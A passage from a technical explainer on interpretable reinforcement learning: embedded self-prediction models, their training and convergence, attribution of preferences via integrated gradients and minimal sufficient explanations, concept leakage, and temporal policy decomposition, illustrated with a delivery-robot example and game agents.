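$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

The combining function Ĉ takes only the GVF vector as input. For the robot, it could compute −1 × steps − 20 × falls + 10 × deliveries, which gives 2.7 for the icy road and 5.5 for the dry one. Changing the dry road's falls prediction from 0 to 0.9 would lower that road's action value by 18, and the robot would take the icy road instead.

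This example is reward decomposition, which Lin and colleagues describe as a special case with known weights and a linear combining function. An ESP model can also learn the combining function, which can be nonlinear. In Tug of War, damage beyond what destroys a base doesn't affect who wins, so no fixed weight per point of damage would be right. If the discount for the GVFs is 0, each prediction is the present feature, and the model becomes an ordinary agent with hand-designed inputs.

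The GVFs are "self-predicting" because they describe the greedy policy of the same agent. Their predictions determine the action values, which determine the policy, which in turn determines what the predictions should be. Suppose an early error makes braking on ice look like the best action. The greedy robot would start to brake, and the correct falls prediction for taking the icy road would rise from 0.123 to 0.818. As the GVF network learned the new number, the action value would drop and the robot would stop braking, which would make the new number wrong again.

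### Two losses

ESP-DQN, Lin and colleagues' training method, is a variant of deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard way to train a network to estimate action values. The agent acts greedily most of the time and randomly otherwise. It stores each step with the state, action, reward, outcome features and next state. Training then repeats four operations:

1. Draw a random batch of stored steps.
2. For each step, find the best next action according to target networks, which are older copies of both networks.
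3. Move the GVF network towards the present features plus the discounted GVFs of that next action.
4. Move the combining function towards the present reward plus the discounted action value of that next action.

For the robot's move onto the icy road, the features are (1, 0, 0) and the exact GVFs of the next action are (1.370, 0.137, 0.822). The GVF target is therefore (2.233, 0.123, 0.740). The action value of driving on the ice is 4.11, so the reward target is −1 + 0.9 × 4.11, or 2.7.

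The target networks keep this feedback loop from changing the targets too quickly, because the policy used to compute the targets changes only when these copies of the networks do. In Tug of War, the copies stayed fixed for 6,000 learning steps at a time. In the other two games, they moved 0.05% of the way towards the current networks at each step.

Each loss adjusts only its own network. If the reward loss could also change the GVF network, it could push the falls prediction to whatever number made the action value more accurate, and the prediction would no longer estimate falls. With separate losses, the combining function takes the predictions as fixed inputs.

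The GVFs need their own targets because the reward alone doesn't determine them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) found this in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, with agents that predict their next several rewards separately. When the researchers trained only on the sum of the predictions, the individual predictions did not converge to the right values, so they gave each one its own target. They also retrained existing Atari game agents to make such predictions with little loss of performance. Engineers who already have a good agent could try the same with an ESP model, but the predictions would then explain the decisions of the new, retrained agent rather than those of the original.

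### What the convergence theorem promises

Lin and colleagues prove that a simplified version, ESP-Table, converges. ESP-Table stores the GVFs in a table and assigns each GVF vector to one of finitely many cells. The combining function is a second table with one action value per cell.

The main condition, Bellman sufficiency, requires that the ordinary Bellman update give the same action value to any two state-action pairs that are in the same cell after a GVF update. If falls were the robot's only feature, the dry road and the gravel road would share a cell, because both have a prediction of 0. Their values are 5.5 and 2.7, so no combining table could give the correct value for both.

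The condition is demanding because it must hold for every combining table and every set of predictions, including bad ones early in training. For example, one action might lead to a state with two predicted steps, and another to a state with an equal chance of one or three. Both average two steps, so the two actions could land in the same cell, but a curved combining function could still value them differently.

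A second condition is that a small enough change in a GVF vector does not move it to another cell. Ordinary rounding satisfies this except on the boundary between two cells, so the proof works only if the updated vectors stay off the boundaries.

The proof assumes these conditions and the usual ones for Q-learning. While the target tables are fixed, the GVF table approaches the result of one exact GVF update. Once it is close enough, the vectors stop changing cells, and the combining table then approaches the result of one ordinary Bellman update. Each refresh of the targets is therefore one slightly inaccurate sweep of the search for the best policy. If the refreshes are far enough apart, the policy becomes and stays optimal, and the GVFs end up as close as desired to those of the optimal policy.

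"Far enough apart" can mean a very long time. Let δ be the smallest amount by which a worse policy falls short of the best possible value in any state where it does fall short. With a reward discount of β, the proof needs each sweep to be accurate to within

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{2\beta}\,\delta$$

This is about 0.6% of δ for the robot's discount of 0.9 and about five billionths of δ for Tug of War's discount of 0.9999. Because this is a worst-case bound, training may work with much less accuracy, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the method also converges when the targets refresh after every update.

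The proof also assumes a single optimal policy. If two routes from the yard were equally good, the action value could settle at 7.1 while the greedy choice kept switching between them, and the prediction for the park would then have no single value to approach. The theorem covers only tables, so the evidence that ESP-DQN works with the neural networks used for Lunar Lander and Tug of War is experimental.

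The link between prediction and decision still holds from the first step of training. A half-trained ESP robot with a falls prediction of 0.4 for the dry road bases its choice on that number, however wrong it is.

### Performance

Requiring an agent to base every decision on a few readable numbers might make it play worse. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared ESP-DQN with two other agents. The first, DQN-full, has the same two networks in sequence but learns from reward alone, with no outcome features or GVF targets. The second, Vanilla DQN, connects the second network directly to the raw input, so it has no bottleneck. The researchers trained each agent from scratch ten times in each game.

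| | Cart Pole and Lunar Lander | Tug of War, 17 features | Tug of War, 131 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP-DQN | No significant difference between the agents by the end of training | Consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% | Learned, but less stably than with 17 |
| DQN-full | Same | Consistently failed to learn | Learned, more slowly than ESP-DQN |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all the agents, including Vanilla DQN, also needed about the same amount of experience to reach their best performance. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did at least as well as both alternatives.

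Lin and colleagues suggest that DQN-full failed with 17 features because squeezing all the information through 17 numbers was too severe a restriction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ESP agent also passed its decisions through 17 numbers and won almost every game. The difference is probably the training signal. Tug of War gives one reward at the end of up to 40 decisions, so DQN-full had to learn what its 17 numbers should represent from wins and losses alone. The ESP agent received a target for each number after every wave.

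The comparison is somewhat uneven because the ESP agents had human-chosen features and the other agents did not. It shows that a readable bottleneck need not reduce performance when the features are good, but not that the ESP design would beat an agent that used the same features in another way. The win rates also come only from games against the one opponent the agents trained against, and each check during training used only ten games.

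### Does a prediction mean the same to the combining function?

The ESP design guarantees that the agent uses the falls prediction, but not that it treats falls as bad or that its use of the number matches how a person would read it.

The robot provides an example. Since every trip ends in one fall or one delivery, any two of its three predictions determine the third. Two very different combining functions therefore give the same action values:

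| Combining function | Icy road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| −1 × steps − 20 × falls + 10 × deliveries | 2.70 | 5.55 |
| 1.222 × steps + 30 × deliveries − 22.222 | 2.70 | 5.55 |

The second function ignores falls and gives extra steps a positive weight, even though the designers penalised both. It matches the first for every state and action as long as the predictions are exact, so the reward loss is the same for both. An explanation based on the second function would give more deliveries and more steps as the robot's reasons for taking the dry road. This would describe the arithmetic correctly, but most people would misunderstand it. The ambiguity that the theorem of Yau and colleagues found in action values recurs at the level of GVFs, since the same GVFs and action values are compatible with different reasons.

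The 17 Tug of War features overlap in a similar way. A player wins exactly when the weakest base at the end belongs to the opponent, so the predictions for the two enemy bases add up to the chance of winning, apart from a tiny effect of discounting. A combining function could add those two and ignore the other 15, but the trained one did not. In one decision that Lin and colleagues analyse, the predicted damage from one type of enemy unit contributed most to the agent's preference.

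Similar problems are well known in concept bottleneck models, most of which classify images. These models first predict concepts that people have named, such as "red wing", and then compute the answer from those predictions, much as an ESP model computes action values from GVFs. The concept scores often carry information beyond what their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so training can encode that information in the score for another concept. A doctor who corrected that score would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the concept it is named after.

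Parisini and colleagues list incomplete concepts and weak training on the concepts among the causes of leakage, and distinguish models that train both parts together from models that train the concepts first. ESP-DQN resembles the second kind, because the reward loss never reaches the GVF network and so cannot add hidden information to the predictions. But *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that leakage also occurs in the second kind when the scores are continuous, because such scores preserve some of the structure of the original data. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that even yes-or-no scores may not prevent it. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the underlying problem is that training a score to contain its concept does not keep other information out.

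GVF outputs are continuous, so the same could happen to the robot. Suppose the reward penalised noise but no feature predicted it. If the GVF network happened to give quiet, safe streets a falls prediction of 0.001 and loud, safe streets 0.002, the combining function could learn to use that difference to detect noise. A resident would then see "falls" given as the reason the robot avoided a street, when the real reason was noise.

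*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage need not be a defect, because concept sets are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model limited to the named concepts will often be inaccurate. It proposes judging a model by intervention instead. If its answers improve when people replace its concept scores with the correct ones, the model is using the concepts properly, even if the scores also contain other information.

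Changing a prediction directly does distinguish the robot's two combining functions. Raising the icy road's falls prediction by 0.1 lowers the first function's value by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. *Prism* (2026) describes a related test on an agent that plays the board game Go. The test replaced the agent's assigned concept in each of 500 states with five alternatives and counted how often the chosen move changed. In another test, making the agent play random moves whenever one concept was active cut its win rate from 100% to 51.8%, although that concept was active in only 15.4% of states. Such results show that a concept matters to the agent's play, but the concept's name can still be misleading.

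Correcting predictions is also a less reliable test than it sounds. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can make a model's answers worse by any amount, even when the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting conditions that researchers had proposed for harmless leakage. In practice people correct only a few concepts, and the remaining errors can then do more damage. Suppose the robot's networks predict 0.15 falls on the icy road instead of the correct 0.123, and 0.793 deliveries instead of the correct 0.740. With the first combining function, which is perfect here, the two errors cancel and the action value is correct at 2.7. Correcting only the falls makes the action value wrong, raising it to 3.2.

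Verghese and colleagues reduce such harm substantially, though not completely, by adding a training penalty for any correction that increases the error. Their method would be harder to apply to an ESP model than to an image classifier. A person can see in a photograph whether the bird has a red wing, but the correct prediction for falls is an average over many possible trips, and finding it usually takes many rollouts.

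When the reward is a known sum of the features, engineers can avoid part of the problem by fixing the weights instead of learning them. They can also remove overlapping features. For example, without the deliveries prediction, the only linear combining function that fits the robot's values in general is 11.11 − 2.11 × steps − 30 × falls. Falls now lower a road's value, as people would expect, but the weight is −30 rather than −20 because the robot also loses a delivery worth 10 each time it falls.

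## Explaining why one action was preferred to another

The robot's GVFs describe each road separately, but explaining why it took the dry road requires a comparison. Lin and colleagues subtract the GVF vector of the rejected action from that of the preferred action. At the junction, taking the dry road instead of the icy one means 0.403 more steps, 0.123 fewer falls and 0.078 more deliveries, all discounted. The size of a difference doesn't show how much it affected the robot's choice. The difference in steps is the largest of the three, but it matters least. How much each difference matters depends on the ESP model's combining function, which turns GVFs into action values.

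### Weighing the differences

Suppose the robot's combining function is 10 × deliveries − 20 × falls − 1 × steps. Each difference then contributes its size times its weight.

| Feature | Dry road | Icy road | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0 | 0.123 | −0.123 | −20 | +2.466 |
| Deliveries | 0.818 | 0.740 | +0.078 | +10 | +0.785 |
| Steps | 2.636 | 2.233 | +0.403 | −1 | −0.403 |
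| Action value | 5.545 | 2.699 | | | +2.847 |

The contributions add up to the difference between the two action values, apart from rounding. The robot prefers the dry road mainly because it predicts fewer falls there. It also predicts slightly more deliveries, and these two advantages far outweigh the longer trip.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its weighted differences add up exactly to the agent's preference. Anyone can redo the sum to confirm that it favours the chosen action, but this does not check whether the agent's predictions are accurate. The robot's explanation would be sound even if the true figure for falls on the icy road were 0.01.

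Soundness also doesn't determine the weights. A weight of about 36.3 for deliveries and 0 for everything else gives 2.847 too, although the robot doesn't use those weights. The weights in the table are better because the robot does use them, and they are the same for every pair of actions it compares.

### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

Three contributions are easy to read, but the larger Tug of War agent has 131. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such lists with the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which is the smallest set of reasons for an action that outweighs all the reasons against it. They defined it for reward components, and Lin and colleagues extended it to ESP models. Write *cᵢ* for the contribution of feature *i*, *P* for the features with positive contributions and *N* for the rest. The MSX is then

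$$\arg\min_{E\subseteq P}|E|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in E}c_i>\sum_{i\in N}|c_i|$$

A program finds this set by sorting the positive contributions from largest to smallest and adding them until their total exceeds the total size of the negative ones. This always gives a smallest set, because if the three largest contributions are not enough, for example, no other three can be.

In the two-road example, the only reason against the dry road is the extra steps, at 0.403. Falls come first in the sorted list, and their 2.466 exceeds 0.403, so falls alone form the MSX. Deliveries alone, at 0.785, would also have been enough. When there are several smallest sets, the sorting rule picks the one with the largest total.

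Suppose a robot with more features compares two longer routes. Falls (+5), deliveries (+4), noise (+2) and battery use (+1) favour the route it chose, while steps (−6) and traffic (−1.5) count against it by a total of 7.5. Falls alone don't outweigh this, but falls and deliveries together come to 9, so they form the MSX. Juozapaitis and colleagues add a set of reasons against the action to show why the MSX can't be any shorter. They drop the smallest reason from the MSX, which leaves 5, and look for the fewest opposing reasons whose total exceeds 5. Steps alone are enough, at 6. If there are no reasons against an action, they leave both sets empty to indicate that the agent rates it at least as good as the alternative in every respect.

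A related method for planning problems (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) assumes the worst possible value for every reason it leaves out, which makes its explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted, because the agent's preference depends on those.

The falls contribution is sufficient to explain the robot's choice of the dry road but not necessary for it, and the two are easy to confuse. Without that contribution, the dry road would still be ahead by 0.381, so the robot would choose it even if both roads were equally likely to make it fall. Salting the icy road would change the choice only if it also improved that road in some other way, for instance by raising its chance of delivery. A resident who read "falls" as the whole explanation might expect the robot to take the icy road once the city had salted it.

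### When the weights change

A learned combining function is usually a neural network, and the effect of one prediction can depend on the others. Suppose the robot's network had learned to treat falls as worse on longer trips, perhaps because a rescuer has further to travel:

$$\hat{C}=10\times\text{deliveries}-\text{steps}-10\times\text{falls}\times\text{steps}$$

The dry road now scores 5.545 and the icy road 2.412, a gap of 3.13. The weight for falls, no longer constant, is −26.4 at the dry road's predictions, where trips are longer, and −22.3 at the icy road's. The contributions add up to 3.63 with the dry road's weights and 2.64 with the icy road's. Neither sum equals the gap, so neither explanation is sound.

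Lin and colleagues solve this with integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each input of a network contributed to its output relative to a reference input, called the baseline. They use the rejected action's predictions as the baseline. The method moves in a straight line from the rejected action's GVF vector *X_b* to the preferred action's vector *X_a*, and averages each weight along the way:

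$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\hat{C}}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b+\alpha(X_a-X_b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the fraction of the journey completed, and the derivative is the effect on the action value of a tiny increase in prediction *i* at that point. To see why the contributions add up, consider how fast the action value changes on the way. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of each derivative times the total difference in that prediction:

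$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\hat{C}\big(X_b+\alpha(X_a-X_b)\big)=\sum_i\frac{\partial\hat{C}}{\partial x_i}\,(X_{a,i}-X_{b,i})$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the full change in value, which is the agent's preference, on the left and the sum of θᵢ times each difference on the right. For the robot, the averaged weights are −24.3 for falls, −1.62 for steps and 10 for deliveries. The contributions of +3.00, −0.65 and +0.78 add up to 3.13. If the combining function is a weighted sum, the average of each weight is the weight itself, and the method gives the same answer as before.

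A computer can't average over infinitely many points, so Lin and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 steps. If the robot's program takes the weights at the start of each of 30 equal segments, the contributions add up to 3.12 instead of 3.13. Using the midpoints instead would give the exact answer here, because the weights change at a constant rate. A network whose output bends sharply may need more steps. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that the approximation improved up to about 300 steps. Engineers can check the error for each explanation with almost no extra computation, by comparing the sum of the contributions with the gap between the two action values.

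### A choice of baseline and a choice of path

In most applications, someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice affects the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list all zeros, the average input and a blurred image among the common options. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them. A contrastive question such as "why the dry road rather than the icy one?" removes much of the arbitrariness because it already specifies the baseline. A different rejected action would rightly give a different explanation.

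Another possible path changes the robot's predictions one at a time, and the contributions still add up to the same total.

| How the predictions change | Falls | Steps | Deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls first, then steps | +2.75 | −0.40 | +0.78 | +3.13 |
| All together, in a straight line | +3.00 | −0.65 | +0.78 | +3.13 |
| Steps first, then falls | +3.25 | −0.90 | +0.78 | +3.13 |

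All three explanations are sound, but the case against the longer trip is more than twice as strong in the last row as in the first. They differ because part of the value depends on falls and steps jointly, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between the two.

One advantage of the straight line for GVFs is that every point on it describes a possible future. A point 30% of the way from the icy road's predictions to the dry road's has exactly the predictions of a robot that takes the dry road with probability 0.3 and the icy road otherwise. A point off the line, such as one that combines the dry road's falls with the icy road's steps, may not describe a possible future. However, the combining function trains only on the predictions for single actions, so its output for points between the two actions' predictions may be unreliable.

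Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a contribution over every possible order, so they don't have to choose one. For the robot's function, this average happens to match the result from the straight line. Their method would attribute a decision or a prediction to what the robot observes, such as its ice sensor reading, whereas an ESP explanation attributes a preference to predicted outcomes. Engineers could use both to trace the choice of road to the prediction of falls, and that prediction to the ice sensor.

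The MSX also loses some of its meaning when the combining function isn't a weighted sum. Suppose a robot multiplies the chance of reaching the customer's door by the chance that the customer is at home, and then by 10. Both chances are 1 for the preferred route and 0 for the rejected one. Each contributes +5, and the preferred route's extra steps contribute −4. Under the sorting rule, reaching the door is sufficient on its own because 5 is more than 4. But if that prediction alone improved, the product would still be 0 and the robot would choose the other route. With a fixed weighted sum, the reasons in the MSX would be enough to produce the preference.

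### Contributions that add up can still mislead

People usually use an explanation to guess what the agent would do if things were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) shows that some attribution methods can be unreliable for this purpose. Its theorem applies to methods whose contributions add up to the difference from the baseline (completeness) and whose contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each model (linearity). Integrated gradients has both properties. If the model could be any of a reasonably rich class of functions, and the baseline lies outside the region of interest, no test based on such contributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves in that region. In the paper's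 experiments with trained models, standard methods often did little better than guessing.

The problem arises even when the combining function has only one input. Suppose a robot predicts how much battery charge it will have left on arrival, 20% by the rejected route and 80% by the preferred one. One combining function rises steadily from 0 at 20% to 5 at 80%. Another rises from 0 at 20% to 6 at 60%, then declines to 5 at 80%, because the network has learned, rightly or wrongly, that very full batteries go with short, unprofitable trips. Charge contributes +5 in both cases. A person would conclude that a route with 90% left would look better still, but that is true only of the first function. Changing the attribution method wouldn't help much. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a model depends on a single input, any complete method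 that assigns nothing to unused inputs must assign the whole difference to that input.

The statement that charge added 5 to the preference is still correct for both functions. The theorem is therefore an objection only to extending an ESP explanation from one comparison to other situations, which people are likely to do when they read the word "because". The problem doesn't arise for models that are weighted sums, since their weights are the same everywhere. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it*, a 2023 post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, argues that attribution methods generally have useful guarantees for simple models, which people could understand anyway, but not for the complex ones that need explaining.

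Later work by Taimeskhanov and Garreau covers the cases between these extremes. They show that for smooth functions, any method that is complete and linear and ignores unused inputs gives roughly the gradient times the difference from the baseline. Under a mild stability condition, the error is at most proportional to the function's greatest curvature. The contributions therefore give some information about nearby behaviour when the combining function curves gently. Still, Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive, because it forces very different methods towards similar answers, and they build their own framework on linearity alone.

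*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the model's answer alone would have allowed. A gradient rules out nothing if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function might change shape just beyond the point being explained. Even a limit on the function's steepness doesn't help. A gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly it can change, and if the person receiving the explanation knows that limit. The theorems don't cover comparisons between two actions, but the same remedy would still apply. Engineers could limit how sharply the combining function bends and publish that limit with the explanations.

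Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. An ESP model suits this approach because its combining function is small and its inputs have names. For example, residents may want to know how high the falls prediction for the dry road would have to be before the robot abandoned that road. With the original weighted sum, raising only that prediction changes the choice at 0.142. In reality, each extra fall also means one fewer delivery, and if the engineers lower the deliveries prediction to match, the choice changes at 0.095. Both queries give definite answers, but someone still has to work out which combinations of predictions could occur.

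### Lunar Lander and Cart Pole

Lin and colleagues tried their explanations on trained agents in three games. In their main Lunar Lander example, the craft is falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent fires its main engine, which it estimates is only slightly better than firing the right engine but much better than firing the left engine or doing nothing.

| Rejected action | Size of the preference | Main contributions | MSX |
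|---|---|---|---|
| Left engine | Large | Velocity, safe landing | Safe landing |
| Do nothing | Large | Velocity | Velocity |
| Right engine | Slight | Distance to goal, right leg in place | Not described in their text |

Most of this makes physical sense. The left engine would speed up the rotation and endanger the landing, and doing nothing would leave the craft falling too fast. Lin and colleagues find the reasons for the slight preference over the right engine more arbitrary but still plausible, because that engine would push the craft sideways. They conclude that such explanations can increase confidence in the agent's reasoning.

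But intuition depends on what the reader expects, so the same reason can seem sensible or suspicious. Velocity, along with distance to the pad, also determined the choice between the main engine and doing nothing for the Lunar Lander agent of Juozapaitis and colleagues. They took this as a warning sign. In a second example from Lin and colleagues, the craft is about to land safely whatever it does, and the landing feature counts against the chosen action. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may be arbitrary, or that doing nothing would land the craft sooner but further from the centre of the goal. The explanation is consistent with both readings and doesn't show which is right.

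Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole test is more rigorous because its right answer doesn't depend on intuition. The cart was near the right end of the track and moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent pushed left, and the cart's position contributed most to that preference, as it should. They then multiplied every number in the state by −1, which produces the mirror image. The physics and the reward are the same in both directions, so the agent should now have pushed right. It pushed left again, towards the nearby edge. The MSX consisted of features about keeping the pole upright, and the danger of leaving the track did not outweigh them.

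The mistake is visible from the action alone, but the explanation gives a clue to its source. Lin and colleagues infer that the agent puts too much weight on the pole's angle and has not learned how important the left boundary is, presumably because it rarely went there in training. However, a contribution is a weight times a difference in predictions, so a small one has two possible causes. The agent may have predicted that it would leave the track but given that prediction too little weight, or it may not have predicted it at all. The raw GVFs can distinguish these cases. If the two actions have nearly the same boundary prediction, the GVF network needs correcting, and if the predictions differ widely, the fault is in the combining function.

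### Tug of War

In Tug of War, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. In the first example, the 17-feature agent has too few Marines to stop enemy Immortals in the top lane. It prefers to buy four Marine buildings and one Baneling building there. Lin and colleagues compare this with buying ten Marine buildings and one Baneling building for the bottom lane. The damage that Immortals will do to the agent's top base contributes most to this preference, and a good human player would give the same reason. The agent predicts that the base will lose 80% of its health if it buys for the bottom lane, and almost none if it buys for the top.

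In the second example, the agent faces an opponent it did not train against. A large enemy force is attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent has 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, which is enough to defend. It buys one Baneling building for that lane and loses the base and the game. The explanation compares this purchase with buying two Marine and four Baneling buildings for the same lane. The agent predicted that the larger purchase would protect the base better, but this was outweighed by the damage it predicted its own Banelings would do in the top lane. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a plan to save money for an attack there. On further analysis, they found that the agent had probably never lost to a bottom-lane attack like this one in training, and they recommend training against more varied opponents.

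In another example, the same type of agent, again facing a new opponent, has a top base with about 35% of its health left. It buys two Baneling buildings for the bottom lane instead of an Immortal building for the top, and loses the top base two waves later. The decisive contribution to this choice is the predicted damage its Banelings will do to the enemy's bottom base. In the earlier game the agent neglected the bottom lane to attack at the top, and here it does the reverse. Together, the two losses suggest that the agent overrates attack when its opponent is unfamiliar, not that it overlooks the bottom lane in particular.

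That would not be surprising, because the opponent is part of the environment that a GVF describes. The agent learned to predict games against its training opponent, whose attacks it had learned to survive. Against a different player, the explanation may faithfully describe the agent's decision even though the predictions behind that decision don't apply to the new opponent.

The last example uses the agent with 131 features, whose contributions Lin and colleagues spread over 11 charts. The agent buys eight Marine buildings for the bottom lane, where enemy Immortals are advancing, rather than five Baneling buildings. The main reason in the MSX is the damage those Immortals would do to the bottom base. The number of Marines contributes almost nothing, while the damage they inflict contributes more, which suggests that the agent values the Marines for what they do. Some of the smaller contributions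 are harder to explain. Marines that survive near the enemy base count in favour of the purchase, but those in the middle of the map count against it, and Lin and colleagues can only guess that the middle is too far away to be useful.

### How much nine decisions can establish

Lin and colleagues explain nine game states, and in three of them the agent makes a clear mistake. These cases are enough to show that an ESP agent can play a complex game well while producing explanations that knowledgeable people recognise, and that an explanation can reveal a fault that more training might fix.

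The cases can't show how often explanations mislead. Lin and colleagues chose the states, so readers can't tell how many uninteresting or confusing explanations they left out. Even if nine randomly chosen states had produced no misleading explanations, the true rate could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. For sufficiently complex functions, the negative theorems of Günther and colleagues hold for any finite number of explanations, so a collection of reassuring examples may not rule out anything about the next decision. Those theorems concern certainty, though, and leave open what a person could conclude with high probability. Günther and colleagues also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for debugging, which is how Lin and colleagues used theirs in the three failures.

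The examples of mistakes are more convincing than the examples of good play. When an explanation matches what an expert would say, the expert may be reading meaning into it. In the failures, a lost base or a broken symmetry is independent evidence that something is wrong. Even then, the researchers knew about the mistake before they interpreted the explanation, which makes a plausible story easier to find. They could test the story by trying to correct the mistake it describes. If the Cart Pole agent undervalues the left boundary, extra training there should increase the boundary's contribution in mirrored states and correct the push. Because a program can mirror any state, it could check thousands of them and count the failures before and after the extra training.

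## Showing when outcomes are expected

According to the robot's explanation, the dry road leads to 0.078 more discounted deliveries than the icy road. That figure combines how likely a delivery is with how soon it comes, so it doesn't show that the icy road is more likely to get the parcel delivered on the robot's first step after the junction, while the dry road is more likely to get it delivered eventually. A customer might care about that difference.

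### One prediction for each step

An expected future outcome (EFO) is the expected value of an outcome feature at one particular future step. Ruggeri and colleagues define it for a state, an action and a policy, just like a GVF. If the present step is step 0, the EFO for step *h* is

$$E_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[F(s_h,a_h)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;a_t=\pi(s_t)\text{ for }t\geq 1\right]$$

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so a GVF is the discounted sum of its EFOs:

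$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}E_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If a feature is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its EFO is the probability that the event happens at that step.

| Step after the junction | Delivery, icy | Fall, icy | Delivery, dry | Delivered by now, icy | Delivered by now, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
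| 3 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.834 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.850 | 0.938 |

On the icy road, each delivery probability is 0.3 times the one above it, because the robot has a 0.3 chance of still being on the road after each step. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, then adding the results, gives the GVF of 0.740.

The parcel is more likely to arrive within two steps on the icy road (0.78) than on the dry road (0.75). For deadlines of three steps or more, the dry road is better. The table also shows that 70% of the falls on the ice happen on the first step, so a warning given after the robot has started driving on the ice will usually be too late.

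Showing three features over 30 steps for two actions requires 180 numbers, which people can only take in as charts. An EFO is still an average at each step, so it doesn't show how outcomes at different steps are related.

### Learning with fixed horizons

An EFO can be learned by averaging records of what happened *h* steps after each action, but only on-policy, because every action in between has to be one the policy would have taken. If an exploring robot brakes on the second step when the greedy policy would not have, what happens on the third step is not evidence about the greedy policy. To learn about rejected actions from exploratory data, Ruggeri and colleagues use fixed-horizon GVFs, in a method they call Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD).

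A fixed-horizon GVF adds up only the first *H* steps. It is 0 when *H* is 0, and each longer horizon builds on the one before:

$$Q^{H}(s,a)=F(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,Q^{H-1}(s',\pi(s'))$$

*H* sweeps of the Bellman GVF operator produce these same numbers from a starting guess of 0. The agent can learn them from experience with off-policy temporal-difference updates, so braking on the following step does not interfere with learning.

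Two neighbouring horizons differ by exactly one step. Subtracting them isolates that step, and dividing by its weight removes the discount:

$$E_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{Q^{h+1}(s,a)-Q^{h}(s,a)}{\gamma^{h}}$$

For deliveries after taking the icy road, the totals for horizons 1 to 4 are 0, 0.540, 0.686 and 0.725. The differences are 0.540, 0.146 and 0.039, and dividing them by 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 recovers 0.6, 0.18 and 0.054.

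De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) introduced the subtraction in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* and pointed out that it tells an agent exactly when to expect its rewards. They also use fixed horizons to choose actions, but that version would give wrong explanations because each horizon then has its own greedy policy. Suppose the robot's only goal were to maximize deliveries. At the junction, it would choose the icy road for horizons up to 3 and the dry road for a horizon of 4. Subtracting the best total for horizon 3 from the best total for horizon 4 would give a 0.079 chance of delivery on the third step after the junction, which is wrong for both roads. TPD avoids this by using the policy being explained at every horizon.

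Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimated EFOs converge to the true ones, under the usual conditions on step sizes and on trying every action. They prove this one horizon at a time. The total for horizon 0 is known to be 0, so the estimate for horizon 1 is just an average of the present feature, and it converges. The target for horizon 2 then stops drifting, so its estimate converges too, and the same argument applies up to the last horizon. Each estimated EFO is the difference between two of these estimates, divided by a fixed number, so it also converges.

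No estimate serves as its own target, which also removes the feedback loop behind the deadly triad. In the earlier example of the robot that always turned back at the thick ice, the single weight grew from 0.1 to about 220 in 100 trips. If each horizon has its own weight, again starting at 0.1, the weight for horizon 3 rises to 0.17 in the first 13 trips, then shrinks to 0.0006 by the hundredth. The weights for longer horizons also shrink eventually, but they can grow much larger first. The weight for horizon 30 would peak at several hundred thousand. In this example, starting all the weights at 0 would prevent this growth.

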